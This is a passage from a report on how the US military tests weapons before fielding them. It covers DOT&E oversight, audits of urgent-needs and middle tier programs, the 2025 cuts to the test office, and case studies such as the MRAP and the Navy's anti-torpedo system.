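Programs can also fail to carry out tests they promised to do later. The Navy's mine-hunting package for its littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, combines an uncrewed boat with helicopter equipment that detects and destroys mines. The Navy fielded two of the helicopter systems in fiscal 2016 without initial operational testing. Nine years later, DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reported that the office still could not determine whether the package was effective, because the Navy had not supplied enough data from everyday use.

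The program office has said it does not intend to run the missing tests. Both helicopter systems had shown low reliability before the Navy released them to the fleet, and the test office judged the boat's minesweeping equipment unsuitable in 2022. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified the package, together with other mine-clearing units, as a replacement for the older minesweepers and helicopters in the Middle East. Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the new ships are now based there.

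#### The MQ-25

The builder's tests nearly replaced independent ones for the MQ-25, a drone that will refuel fighters from an aircraft carrier. The Navy had planned an operational assessment, including trials at sea, before deciding whether to start production. After production delays, it changed the criteria for that decision in December 2022 so that it could rely on test flights from 2019 to 2021, which used a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

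DOT&E judged this evidence inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications from the aircraft the Navy would buy, and Boeing flew it from a Boeing ground station rather than the one the fleet will use. DOT&E had not observed the flights, and the Navy had not intended them as an operational assessment at the time.

Further delays postponed the production decision, and the first test aircraft arrived in May 2025. DOT&E approved a new test master plan that November but still wants a proper assessment, with carrier flights, before the Navy declares the drone ready for use. In this case the office objected in time for the Navy to act, largely because the program was so late.

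#### Self-guiding weapons

Two weapons that steer themselves to a target also reached the fleet early. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which uses its own sensors to find and identify ships, began with an urgent request from the Pacific Fleet in 2008. The Navy announced in early 2023 that it would field an improved version before the full operational test. The test office produced its early fielding report in April, seven months before the missile entered service. Data collection for the full test began in July 2024. So far the live shots have taken place in benign conditions, and harder conditions have been tested in simulation.

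The other is the Mk 48 torpedo, for which the Navy developed an urgent software update for shallow water. The office issued its early fielding report in February 2024, and the Navy fielded the update a month later. Earlier tests had been too unrealistic for the office to judge the torpedo's performance from launch to target. In May 2025 the Navy gathered more data by firing 30 torpedoes in two fleet exercises. The office dropped the program from operational test oversight in July and did not evaluate the results.

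#### A fast program with adequate testing

The Marine Corps' Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, also a middle tier program, is a counterexample. The boat can travel to a patrol area largely by itself and launch small attack drones. According to DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, the Marines tried out five prototypes in fiscal 2023. The office reviewed the test plan, agreed with it and watched the trials. The boats reached their patrol area, fired at simulated targets and maneuvered safely around other vessels.

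DOT&E rated this early assessment adequate for its purpose of guiding further development. The trial was not meant to show whether the boat was effective, and it collected no data on cyber defenses. In September 2023 the Marine Corps ended the middle tier program and planned to restart it on the standard route in fiscal 2027. Independent testers can evidently take part in a program on a fast route, though it may have been easier to include them here because the boats were not about to enter service.

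### How directors have talked about speed

The test office already supported getting equipment to troops quickly in 2005. In DOT&E's *FY 2005 Annual Report* (2005), David Duma named direct support to troops as one of the year's three main themes, alongside informing buyers and securing enough resources for tests. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016), J. Michael Gilmore emphasized realistic testing instead, arguing that real preparedness depends on testing weapons in the environments where troops will use them.

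The office has since begun to describe speed as part of its job. DOT&E's *2022 Annual Report* includes a section titled "Testing to determine how weapons work, faster". In the *FY 2023 Annual Report*, acting director Raymond O'Toole wrote of helping to deliver weapons "at the speed of need". Carroll Quade went further in the fiscal 2025 report, calling rapid fielding a top priority of the Secretary and writing that the office "plays a key role in realizing this objective".

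Quade's plan to merge the stages of testing also calls for rigorous statistics and for checking simulations against live results. If programs do all of this, they could save time without losing much evidence. The introduction also says the office maintains its objectivity and independence. But a director who has promised to speed up fielding may find it harder to argue that a particular weapon should wait.

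DOT&E is more guarded about individual programs. The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, is likely to arrive 12 to 18 months late. The Navy still wants its first patrol to take place in fiscal 2030, so it is looking for time to save after delivery, when the operational test is due. That leaves the test with a late start and a fixed end date. DOT&E recommended that the Navy make sure "schedule pressures" do not compromise the test.

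Outsiders may find it harder to follow such warnings in future. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO replied that federal law requires an unclassified annual report, published online. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the public reports had ended. In mid-August the old files were still on the office's site for anyone who knew the address, and POGO has posted its own set of links.

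## What auditors found in urgent-needs programs

Many urgent programs are too small for the test office's oversight list, so its annual reports are a poor guide to them. Some are on the list, including the Navy's anti-torpedo system, but most of the public evidence comes from auditors, who studied urgent programs closely during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when requests for urgent equipment rose sharply. According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010), the Army received about 20 requests a year before the wars and about 290 a month in 2009, though officials estimated that 97% were for equipment the Army already had. A separate GAO report, *Warfighter Support* (2011), put the Pentagon's funding for urgent needs at $76.9 billion or more for fiscal 2005 to 2010.

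### Delivery times

The best evidence on delivery times is in GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012). GAO started with the 70 joint requests (those affecting more than one military service) that the Pentagon's Joint Staff approved between April 2008 and December 2010. It selected all 14 estimated to cost more than $100 million and 14 chosen at random from the rest, then dropped three. The remaining 25 requests led to 45 projects. Thirty of these had enough schedule data to follow from approval to delivery, and 21 of those had reached troops.

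Twenty-six of the 30 projects met the Pentagon's two-year limit or expected to. The 21 delivered projects took a median of 13 months, while a standard program generally takes at least two years and sometimes decades. Officials said they approved a request only if they expected to meet it within two years, which explains part of this success. But 19 projects fell behind their own schedules, 12 of them by three months or more.

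Officials blamed problems with funding, contracts and testing. In one project, the testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks, about half that. This is the clearest case in these audits of testing being shortened to meet a delivery date, but GAO did not name the project or report what the shorter test missed. Officials on another project called their testers extremely cooperative and said they had discussed the test plan with them early.

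Testing before delivery could also catch bad equipment. The Pentagon's counter-bomb agency tested two detectors for buried bombs that contain no metal, and both failed at first. An Army laboratory fixed one, called Minehound, but the faults in the other, which the agency had originally chosen, took longer to fix. The tests and repairs contributed to a ten-month wait for funding, but without them troops might have received a detector that did not meet the requirements.

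The two-year figure concerns only dates. A device that arrived after a year and did not work would still count as on time.

### Missing evidence on performance

GAO's 2010 report covered performance as well as speed. GAO staff visited forces in the region and studied 23 cases: 11 joint, six Army and six Marine Corps. They chose the cases for variety and importance, so the results are not representative of all urgent requests. All but one of the systems reached troops within two years of a theater commander's endorsement.

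The joint urgent-needs process had no formal way for senior officials to learn how well the equipment worked. The Army monitored the equipment it sponsored, but mainly for its own purposes. None of the databases that GAO reviewed recorded whether fielded equipment was effective. Under Army policy, staff were to close a request 120 days after the scheduled delivery date if they had heard nothing, so they could close one without knowing whether the equipment had arrived.

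In one case, troops asked for round-the-clock airborne surveillance to counter roadside bombs, but the system they received, Angel Fire, worked only in daylight. It was in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the request, which the troops' command withdrew in December 2008. Joint officials told GAO that the responsible service had not tracked the system's effectiveness or reported back after the first delivery.

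Angel Fire could not provide surveillance at night. Discovering this did not require a long test, but someone had to compare what troops had requested with what they received and act on the difference. Daytime surveillance may still have been much better than none, but officials could not tell how much it helped without performance data.

In a 2011 report, GAO identified at least 31 Pentagon organizations that handle urgent needs. It found that most of those it surveyed by questionnaire did not collect all the data needed to judge how well their equipment performed. At one, the evidence of success was "largely anecdotal". More than a third did not collect or provide the information that the joint and service tracking systems needed.

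Several of these organizations worked on the same problems, which gave the Pentagon a chance to compare their equipment. The Army and the Marine Corps each developed a mine roller, which a vehicle pushes ahead to set off buried bombs. The Marine Corps version cost about $85,000 and the Army's between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which worked better, and GAO found that the Pentagon had not tested them against each other. The counter-bomb agency helped pay for both but could not make the services choose one.

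GAO also found that some organizations worked well together. In one case, officials combined eight related requests into a single surveillance system for protecting bases, and the Army delivered it about six months after the money arrived.

### The 2016 audit of counter-bomb equipment

In 2006 the Pentagon set up an organization, known by 2016 as the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency, to get equipment against roadside bombs to troops quickly. Inside Defense reported that GAO had found the organization lacked a reliable measure of its overall effectiveness. In a later follow-up, GAO noted signs of improvement. By August 2014, the agency's own data showed better results across its projects and shorter average delivery times.

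The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016) covered 95 projects, worth $1.6 billion, that the agency had ended or handed over to the services and commands between October 2012 and July 2015. The auditors examined six closely, five because of their high cost and one because Congress had asked about it.

The agency handed over eight of the 95 projects, which cost $112.5 million, without enough data to conclude whether the equipment worked in the field. It had ended 24 of the 95, so these eight made up 11% of the 71 it handed over. It handed over another eight without any assessment, for reasons such as a service wanting to do more development itself. The auditors agreed that those eight did not need an assessment, but found that staff had not asked the director for the required waiver.

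The eight projects without enough data may have worked well. The agency's director said it had run separate tests of their baseline performance, though these did not provide enough information for a conclusion. The auditors also found the agency's procedures effective when staff followed them.

The clearest waste involved WRITE, software for collecting and sharing information about roadside bombs. In January 2012 an agency manager proposed giving the Army the current, untested version. The agency transferred it in April 2013, after spending $6.1 million on development. The Army spent another $10.9 million over two years before deciding that the software would not perform as expected and was not worth the cost. The agency's director replied that the Army had wanted a fast transfer to avoid paying for the same work twice. The Army also planned to reuse parts of the software, so not all the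 money was lost.

Audits like this one can show that a required assessment is missing, but not how the same equipment would have performed after a full operational test, because auditors had no fully tested batch to compare it with. They also cannot quantify the casualties that better testing might have prevented, or those that earlier delivery did prevent.

### Why assessment after fielding broke down

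The urgent route was supposed to replace some testing before deployment with evidence from troops using the equipment. From 2012, the Joint Staff's manual required an assessment within 90 days of the first delivery, and in 2015 it extended the limit to six months. The Department of Defense Inspector General asked for the assessments of four joint urgent projects that the counter-bomb agency had handed over, but the Joint Staff found none on file. Its officials had sent e-mail reminders but had no effective way to make anyone comply.

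In 2007 the Joint Staff drafted a rule for reporting on performance, but the draft failed, partly because the commands running the wars and the services disagreed about who should do the reporting. According to officials who spoke to GAO, the commands said that their resources were committed to operations and that the services should do it. The services said it was the responsibility of the commands, which used the equipment.

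Officials on 15 of the 45 projects in GAO's 2012 study reported difficulties because units rotated in and out of the war zone. Equipment sometimes reached a unit that had not asked for it and might not have known what problem it was meant to solve.

From January 2005 to December 2013, testers from the Army's test command lived with units in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan and collected data on the equipment there. The command ended this work as American forces withdrew, and did not tell the counter-bomb agency. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the agency's staff then gathered the data for most assessments after units had come home, using interviews, surveys and unit reports. They also used tests run in the United States by program managers and contractors, who had a stake in the equipment.

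The agency's own rules made the assessment a condition for one approval, the transfer of a project to a service. But troops already had the equipment by the time of the transfer, and officials approved it even when the assessment read "insufficient data to assess". In a standard major program, by contrast, full production has to wait for the test office's report.

Formal waivers probably explain little of this. A 2004 law let the Secretary of Defense authorize an official to waive testing and other rules when an equipment shortage had led to combat deaths. GAO found that the Secretary's office had used this authority only four times by early 2010.

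Even a diligent unit would have struggled to replace a test with field reports. If testers bury 20 dummy bombs and a detector finds 18, they know it missed two. A patrol that finds 18 real bombs does not know how many it missed, and if an attack follows, the bomb may have been a type the detector was not built to find. Field reports do cover a real enemy and tired, busy users, which a test range can only imitate, so the two kinds of evidence work best together.

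### Newer audits of counter-drone equipment

Equipment for stopping small drones now raises similar questions. *Department of Defense Counter-UAS* (Gettinger, 2025), a briefing for Congress, lists the Pentagon's ability to test this equipment among the issues lawmakers might consider.

The most recent audit looked at a different problem, the rules for using counter-drone equipment in the United States. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) identified more than 20 policies, orders, manuals and other documents on the subject. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, the inspector general found that the approvals needed to deploy the equipment differed "drastically by service" and recommended clearer policy so that bases could get protection more easily. The advisory covers who may use the equipment and where, and does not establish whether it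 stops drones.

The Pentagon set up a task force in August 2025 to deliver counter-drone equipment faster. Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* credits it with more than $30 million in rapid purchases. The Pentagon reports that the task force has also conducted operational assessments. These are better than no assessments, but they are not independent, because the task force is also responsible for delivering the equipment.

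### The case for fielding early

Waiting for better evidence can also cost lives. By July 2008, improvised bombs accounted for about 75% of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Troops facing that threat need better equipment than they have, even if it falls well short of the full requirement.

Suppose a new jammer has a 60% chance of working and would save five lives a month if it did. Holding it back for a six-month test would lose 18 lives on average (0.6 × 5 × 6). If it doesn't work, it might still make troops overconfident, leading to, say, two deaths a month. Fielding it at once would then lose about five lives on average (0.4 × 2 × 6), so early fielding is clearly better.

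If the equipment has only a 20% chance of working, waiting becomes the better choice, because delay would lead to six deaths on average and early fielding to almost ten. A short test that can separate likely successes from likely failures is therefore very valuable, even if it leaves many questions open. If the longer test can run while troops are already using the equipment, most of the deaths from delay can be avoided.

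The Pentagon's purchase of MRAPs, heavily armored trucks designed to resist mines, is the best example of this approach. Sullivan (2009) called the purchase successful in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO. The Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies in early 2007 and ordered just four vehicles from each for the first blast and driving tests. One company could not deliver in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. Later orders depended on the results of progressively harder tests.

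The program kept much of the standard testing. The test office approved the program's master plan in 2007. Developmental testing had three phases. The first included a limited trial by users. The second added radios and other mission equipment, along with blasts at the desired level of protection. The third used the more powerful bombs then emerging and included up to 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle. All six variants also went through initial operational testing. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2010 report that rapid fielding does not mean bypassing testing.

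In the program's main departure from the usual order, the Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 by May 2008, and testing finished in June. In its 2008 review, GAO warned that this overlap increased the risks to performance, upkeep and cost, because late test results might require design changes.

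Some of those risks came true. The Army's evaluators rated every variant survivable, but effective and suitable only with limitations. The vehicles were large and heavy, had poor mobility, and could not cover some of the areas around them with their weapons. Some needed design changes after production. A survey of more than 300 soldiers found that they were satisfied overall but considered the vehicles a poor fit for narrow city streets and rough ground. The Pentagon then bought an all-terrain version for Afghanistan. GAO found that this version arrived ahead of schedule and had no major problems in testing or early use.

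Testing does not seem to have caused most of the delay. The first vehicles were ready for operational use about 33 months after Marine commanders asked for better protection, and 21 of those months passed before the first contract. The Marine Corps had initially tried to meet the need by adding armor to its existing light vehicles.

Sullivan thought other programs could copy the simple requirements and proven technology, but not the top-priority status or the nearly unlimited money. The vehicles were also easier to test than many autonomous systems. Their most important job was to protect the crew from an explosion, and testers could check that directly by setting off bombs under a few of them. A robot that has to recognize a hidden bomb would need tests in many more places and conditions before anyone could be as confident in it.

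## Audits of the middle tier pathway and of the test office

Most urgent programs are small, but a middle tier program can be as large as anything the Pentagon buys. According to GAO, the pathway also grew quickly, from 35 active programs in 2019 to nearly 100 in April 2022. GAO has since audited both the pathway and the test office, which lost most of its civilian posts in 2025 while the pathway was still growing.

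### Unreliable data on fast programs

For its 2023 review, GAO chose 15 active, unclassified programs with a combined cost of more than $12 billion from the Air Force, Army, Navy and Special Operations Command. It picked them for variety, so they do not represent the whole pathway. GAO compared the data the services reported on these programs with data from the offices that oversee the pathway.

The services had given the under secretary for acquisition, who oversees the pathway, some inaccurate data, partly because the Pentagon's guidance did not make clear what to report. The under secretary therefore could not see clearly how the programs were organized, what they covered and what technology they relied on.

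Bad data can weaken independent testing as well as the work of the under secretary, who buys weapons. The test office's director decides which middle tier programs to put on the oversight list. Without accurate information about what each program is building, the director will struggle to tell which ones most need outside testers.

Programs can also stay on the pathway longer than its five-year limit suggests. A program can run several efforts, at once or one after another, each with its own five-year limit. For programs that joined before December 30, 2019, the five years generally started only when the service first committed money. The Army put the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, on the pathway in 2018, but its five years began in 2021.

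A prototyping program must leave troops with something they can use, which the Pentagon defines as "any military utility for an operational user that can be fielded". Even a virtual prototype can qualify, so a program meeting its deadline is weak evidence that the intended weapon works.

GAO also compared the services' policies with four principles that successful companies follow in developing products. These companies make a sound business case, design in repeated cycles, learn from early customers, and postpone features that are not ready. Each service's policy partly followed at least some of the principles.

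Postponing features is the most useful of these for protecting tests. A late program can move its delivery date, shorten its tests or postpone features, and postponing features may let it keep both the date and the tests. The Pentagon agreed with 25 of GAO's 26 recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

### Immature technology on a five-year schedule

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs. Twenty-three of these are on the middle tier pathway, with a planned cost of at least $49 billion. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs (45%) entered the pathway with immature technology between 2018 and 2025.

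The Pentagon uses a nine-level scale to rate how ready a technology is. GAO counts most technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic operating conditions. It accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are difficult. Some of the 18 programs started at level 3 or 4, when engineers are still testing ideas and parts in the laboratory.

The true share may be higher than 45%, because 11 programs started without identifying their critical technologies, the step that prompts the Pentagon to check whether those technologies are ready. The Army did not identify the XM30's critical technologies until seven years after it put the vehicle on the pathway, and it then found several of them immature.

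These programs have been slow despite joining a fast pathway. Of the eight GAO looked at that are still on the pathway, seven need more development before troops can use the result. Two hypersonic missile programs have delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. The Air Force now expects the first usable version of its new B-52 bomber engines 14 years after it put them on the pathway. A Navy anti-ship missile program left the pathway early with nothing to field.

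The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, began with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the F-15EX updates a fighter that the Air Force has flown for decades. But GAO sees growing evidence that the pathway is not delivering usable weapons faster.

Immature technology can use up the schedule before outside testers have anything realistic to test. For example, the Army canceled the operational demonstration of its air-launched effects drones because the technology was not ready. In most of GAO's examples, though, the program kept working and the date slipped. Those delays are better evidence that the pathway's dates are unrealistic than that programs cut tests to meet them.

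The standard route shows clearer signs of compression. GAO found eight major programs that had delayed steps such as initial operational testing or the full production decision without officially delaying the date when the weapon should be ready for use. The time available for testing can shrink even when that date does move. The first Columbia-class submarine's date for first use has slipped by six months, but the program expects delivery to be at least 18 months late. That leaves about a year less between delivery and first use, when the operational test is due.

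GAO expects more of these final dates to slip, which would restore some of the testing time. If the dates hold, testing is one of the few activities programs can still shorten.

GAO recommended that programs on fast pathways either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed.

### The May 2025 memo

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*. It also ended contractor support within seven days.

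Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order and had filled 106 of them. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 82 civilians and 12 military members. The different totals help explain why some accounts describe the cut as "more than half" and others as about three-quarters. Going from 94 people to 45 is a cut of 52%, while going from 126 civilian posts to 30 is a cut of 76%.

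The office has since regained some civilian posts, reaching 45 by January 2026. GAO broke the figures down by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to the official totals of 30 and 45, but the first adds up to only 89 of the 126 posts. Two directorates that the office closed may account for some of the difference. One handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

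Space and cyber together are back up to 18 of their original 24 posts, but air, naval and land, which presumably cover most drones, uncrewed boats and robotic vehicles, have only 19 of their original 48.

The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. These totals are higher than POGO's, which include only programs flagged for operational testing, but the two counts fell by similar amounts (92 and 99).

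Some programs left the list for reasons other than the smaller staff. According to Military Times, GAO found that some had finished testing, ended, or merged with other programs. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The public accounts of GAO's findings do not give a number for each reason, so it is unclear how many programs would have stayed on the list if the office had kept its staff.

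### How a smaller staff changes an evaluation

The office's action officers assess individual weapons programs. The cuts made it harder for them to judge test plans, watch tests and examine the results, but did not change the director's legal powers.

The shorter oversight list only partly made up for the smaller staff. In fiscal 2024 the office had about 2.1 programs per authorized civilian post. With 173 programs and 45 posts, it would have about 3.8 per post. This ratio is a rough guide to each officer's workload, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military staff and contractors. But GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle.

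An officer who oversees twice as many programs has half as much time for each. That may be enough time to check that a test plan includes the required sections, but not to argue with a program manager over whether the plan needs 16 flights instead of 10. The office might still approve the same number of plans each year, so its annual totals would not show that reviews had become less thorough.

Officers also told GAO that they now cover programs outside their field. They identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and radio signals. An officer new to the subject might approve a test against outdated jammers without realizing that a current enemy would use stronger ones. This kind of mistake is especially risky when testing drones that depend on radio links or satellite navigation.

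The officers also lost access to the central database of test data for about two months, when contract work by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) stopped. IDA, a nonprofit research center, manages the Pentagon's raw test data and supplied the office with analysts. At the same time, officers were taking over programs from departed colleagues, according to a letter to Hegseth that quotes GAO's findings at length (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). An officer who inherits a program without its test history has to rely more on summaries from the program office.

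The cuts also reduced the office's secure workspace. Staff can work on highly classified material only in approved rooms, so fewer rooms mean less time with the data. This is likely to matter most for stealthy aircraft, cyber defenses and electronic warfare, where many of the important results are secret.

The office's leadership also lost influence. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career civil servants, and were roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. The reorganization removed their positions and gave their work to action officers who already had other duties. A general who runs a weapons program may find these officers easier to ignore.

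The finding that these changes make faulty weapons more likely to reach troops is based largely on what the officers told GAO. They know the work best, but they would benefit from a larger office. The staffing figures and the interruption in data access are harder to dispute. GAO also interviewed other Pentagon officials, and the Pentagon provided technical comments on a draft.

Military Times notes that GAO reported a risk but did not identify any faulty weapon that had got through. The lack of a known failure so far is weak evidence that the smaller office is adequate, because the audit ended only 13 months after the memo and many of the weapons the office stopped watching may not see heavy use for years. The risk GAO described was also of "undocumented shortfalls", which are difficult to find when fewer people are looking.

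### Avoiding required tests

Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier pathway. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of the pathway's roughly 110 active efforts.

Officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live fire tests that the law would otherwise require. The services have an incentive to do this, since a middle tier program of any size can usually reach production without the initial operational test required for a major program.

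GAO warned that this could happen but did not report a case in which a service had chosen the pathway for this reason. The July assessment found that programs have largely used the pathway to develop immature technology that the Pentagon considers important, partly because they lack another way to get it ready. Better funding for early development might therefore reduce misuse of the pathway more than stricter test rules would.

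The effect on testing can be the same whatever a program's motive for choosing the middle tier pathway. New technology usually needs more independent testing than a proven design, but almost half of the programs in GAO's assessment brought immature technology to this pathway, where the test office oversees few programs.

The cost threshold for a major program has also risen, which further weakens the testing requirement. GAO now puts it at $1 billion for development or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars, up from $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Fewer programs on any pathway now count as major on cost alone, so the director's choice of programs for the oversight list matters more.

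### The case for the cuts

Hegseth's memo described some of the office's work as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. There is some overlap to remove, since each military service has its own operational testers and the office reviews many of the same tests. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's processes.

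A second reviewer can still be useful, because the services' testers belong to the service that wants the weapon. Any saving from reducing the second review also depends on the first being thorough. In their letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked how the Pentagon had accounted for cuts to the services' own testing.

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. It renamed the process the Warfighting Acquisition System and replaced the officials in charge of groups of programs with "portfolio acquisition executives". In a speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

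The argument resembles the case for fielding urgent equipment early. The major programs in GAO's assessment take about 12 years on average, and an enemy can use that time to prepare for the equipment each program will replace. A greater risk that some programs waste money could be worth accepting if others deliver much sooner.

But not all acquisition risk is financial. If a drone has an undiscovered fault, the program passes that risk on to the unit that uses it. As with the hypothetical jammer in the previous section, the right choice depends on how likely the equipment is to work. Independent testers help to estimate that probability, so with fewer of them, the Pentagon will find it harder to tell which risks are worth taking.

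The overhaul might improve testing in some ways. The accompanying strategy calls for plans to mature the technology in middle tier programs, which could address one of GAO's main criticisms. It also calls for the Pentagon to tailor test plans to each program's size and type and to the organization responsible for the tests. Depending on who decides, tailoring could remove either wasteful tests or useful ones.

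GAO puts the planned cost of the 104 weapons programs at more than $2.4 trillion, about 8,000 times the promised yearly saving. The control system for new GPS satellites cost more than $7 billion over 13 years before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it. Preventing one failure of that size would save enough to fund about 23 years of the work Hegseth cut. However, the test office existed throughout those 13 years and did not prevent that failure.

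Critics doubted from the start that the remaining staff could do what the law requires. A former official from the first Trump administration said the office would have only "a couple of handfuls of people" for the job. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the move "reckless and damaging". The Stimson Center argued that money wasted on faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the savings.

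Neither side has published a full comparison of costs and benefits. Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026, a year after the memo, the Pentagon had not produced an analysis to justify the reorganization. They also asked who had calculated the $300 million figure, and how.

### What Congress and the office have done since

Congress responded in the defense law of December 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also calls for resources for contracts with federally funded research centers, such as the one IDA runs. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting these requirements.

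In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. According to Military Times, the office had not submitted that report by May 2026. In June, it was still analyzing its staff and workload.

The test office's director has tried to repair some of the damage. Besides adding civilian posts, the director told GAO of plans to make the deputies' jobs senior supervisory positions, though at a lower rank than before.

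How the office chooses which programs to oversee remains disputed. Warren asked Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, about this in the summer of 2025. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, Henninger promised to review requests from Congress to add programs but did not commit to accepting them all.

In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross asked whether the services or defense companies had helped decide which programs to remove in 2025. If they had, the organizations that build and buy weapons would have influenced which ones escaped independent review. The lawmakers also asked for the office's criteria and a list of any programs it had added or removed since. They noted that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report on test policy.

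Outsiders now have more difficulty following these decisions. DOT&E's *Publications* page recorded that the office approved a version of its oversight list for public release in May 2026. The office's later page, *T&E Oversight List* (2026), links only to a version that requires a Pentagon access card. Without a current public list, readers of the office's findings cannot tell whether the office found no problems with a program or did not oversee it.

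GAO made no formal recommendations in its June review, but raised three issues for Congress:

- whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle tier and other programs that do not count as major;
- whether the director has enough authority over staffing and the rank of the office's leaders;
- whether the Pentagon needs its own database of test results, and the office more secure workspace.

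The House version of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) addresses some of this. One section covers the office's deputy directors, and another would create a "test and evaluation repository". The House Armed Services Committee describes the repository as a central record of test facilities that the military could use, together with regional test hubs. It might help programs find a free range sooner, but it would not be the database GAO had in mind, because it would not give action officers direct access to test data.

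No section heading in the House bill's part on research and testing mentions oversight of middle tier programs, although lawmakers could deal with it elsewhere. They were still working on the bill in the autumn, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on October 6. Unless the final law requires the test office to oversee these programs, its director will continue to choose which ones to watch, with the staff the Secretary allows.

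## Three systems used before their operational tests

Public records show what happened, from first use onward, to three systems that the US military used before their full operational tests: a Navy defense against torpedoes, the Predator drone and the Global Hawk drone. Annual totals and audits rarely provide this history for a single system. The Navy gave up on the torpedo defense. The Predator became one of the best-known aircraft of the war in Afghanistan. The Global Hawk flew missions for nine years, did badly in its operational test, and then improved.

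These systems also differ in how much they do by themselves. A pilot on the ground steers the Predator with a stick, while the Global Hawk flies a programmed route without anyone steering it. In the torpedo defense system, software monitors sound for threats, a sailor gives the order to launch, and the interceptor then steers itself to the target.

### The Navy's anti-torpedo system

The US Navy had worked for more than ten years on a way to destroy torpedoes before they reach a ship. In March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank after an explosion that investigators blamed on a torpedo. According to *SSTD TWS & CAT*, an entry in DOT&E's fiscal 2014 annual report, the Navy sped up the work because of the sinking and an urgent request from its Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East. It also decided to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships instead of destroyers.

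A carrier with the system tows a long cable of underwater microphones. Software searches the sound for an approaching torpedo, estimates its position, alerts the crew and prepares the launch settings. The interceptor is a small torpedo, less than seven inches wide, that homes in on the incoming one and explodes. The full design also included active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes.

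In November 2013 the Navy carried out a quick reaction assessment on the carrier *George H. W. Bush* off Virginia. The crew, with help from contractors, fired five interceptors at practice torpedoes. Three of the five interceptors had electric motors that the Navy uses only for tests. The carrier left for the Middle East with the system in February 2014.

A month later the Navy found a fault in the interceptor's safety and arming device, which keeps the warhead from exploding until the right moment. DOT&E wrote that the fault would "significantly reduce the effectiveness" of the weapon. The Navy designed a fix but could not install it in the interceptors on board because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule. The carrier returned in November after about eight months at sea with interceptors the Navy knew were faulty.

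DOT&E issued its early fielding report in April, two months after the carrier left, and an update about the fault in August. The Navy had no way to check during a sea trial whether the device had worked, so more trials like those of November 2013 might not have revealed the fault, and better measurement would have helped more than extra time.

#### Why the trials were misleading

The trials showed that a well-aimed interceptor could detect and home in on some practice torpedoes, but almost every test condition made this easier than it would be in a real attack.

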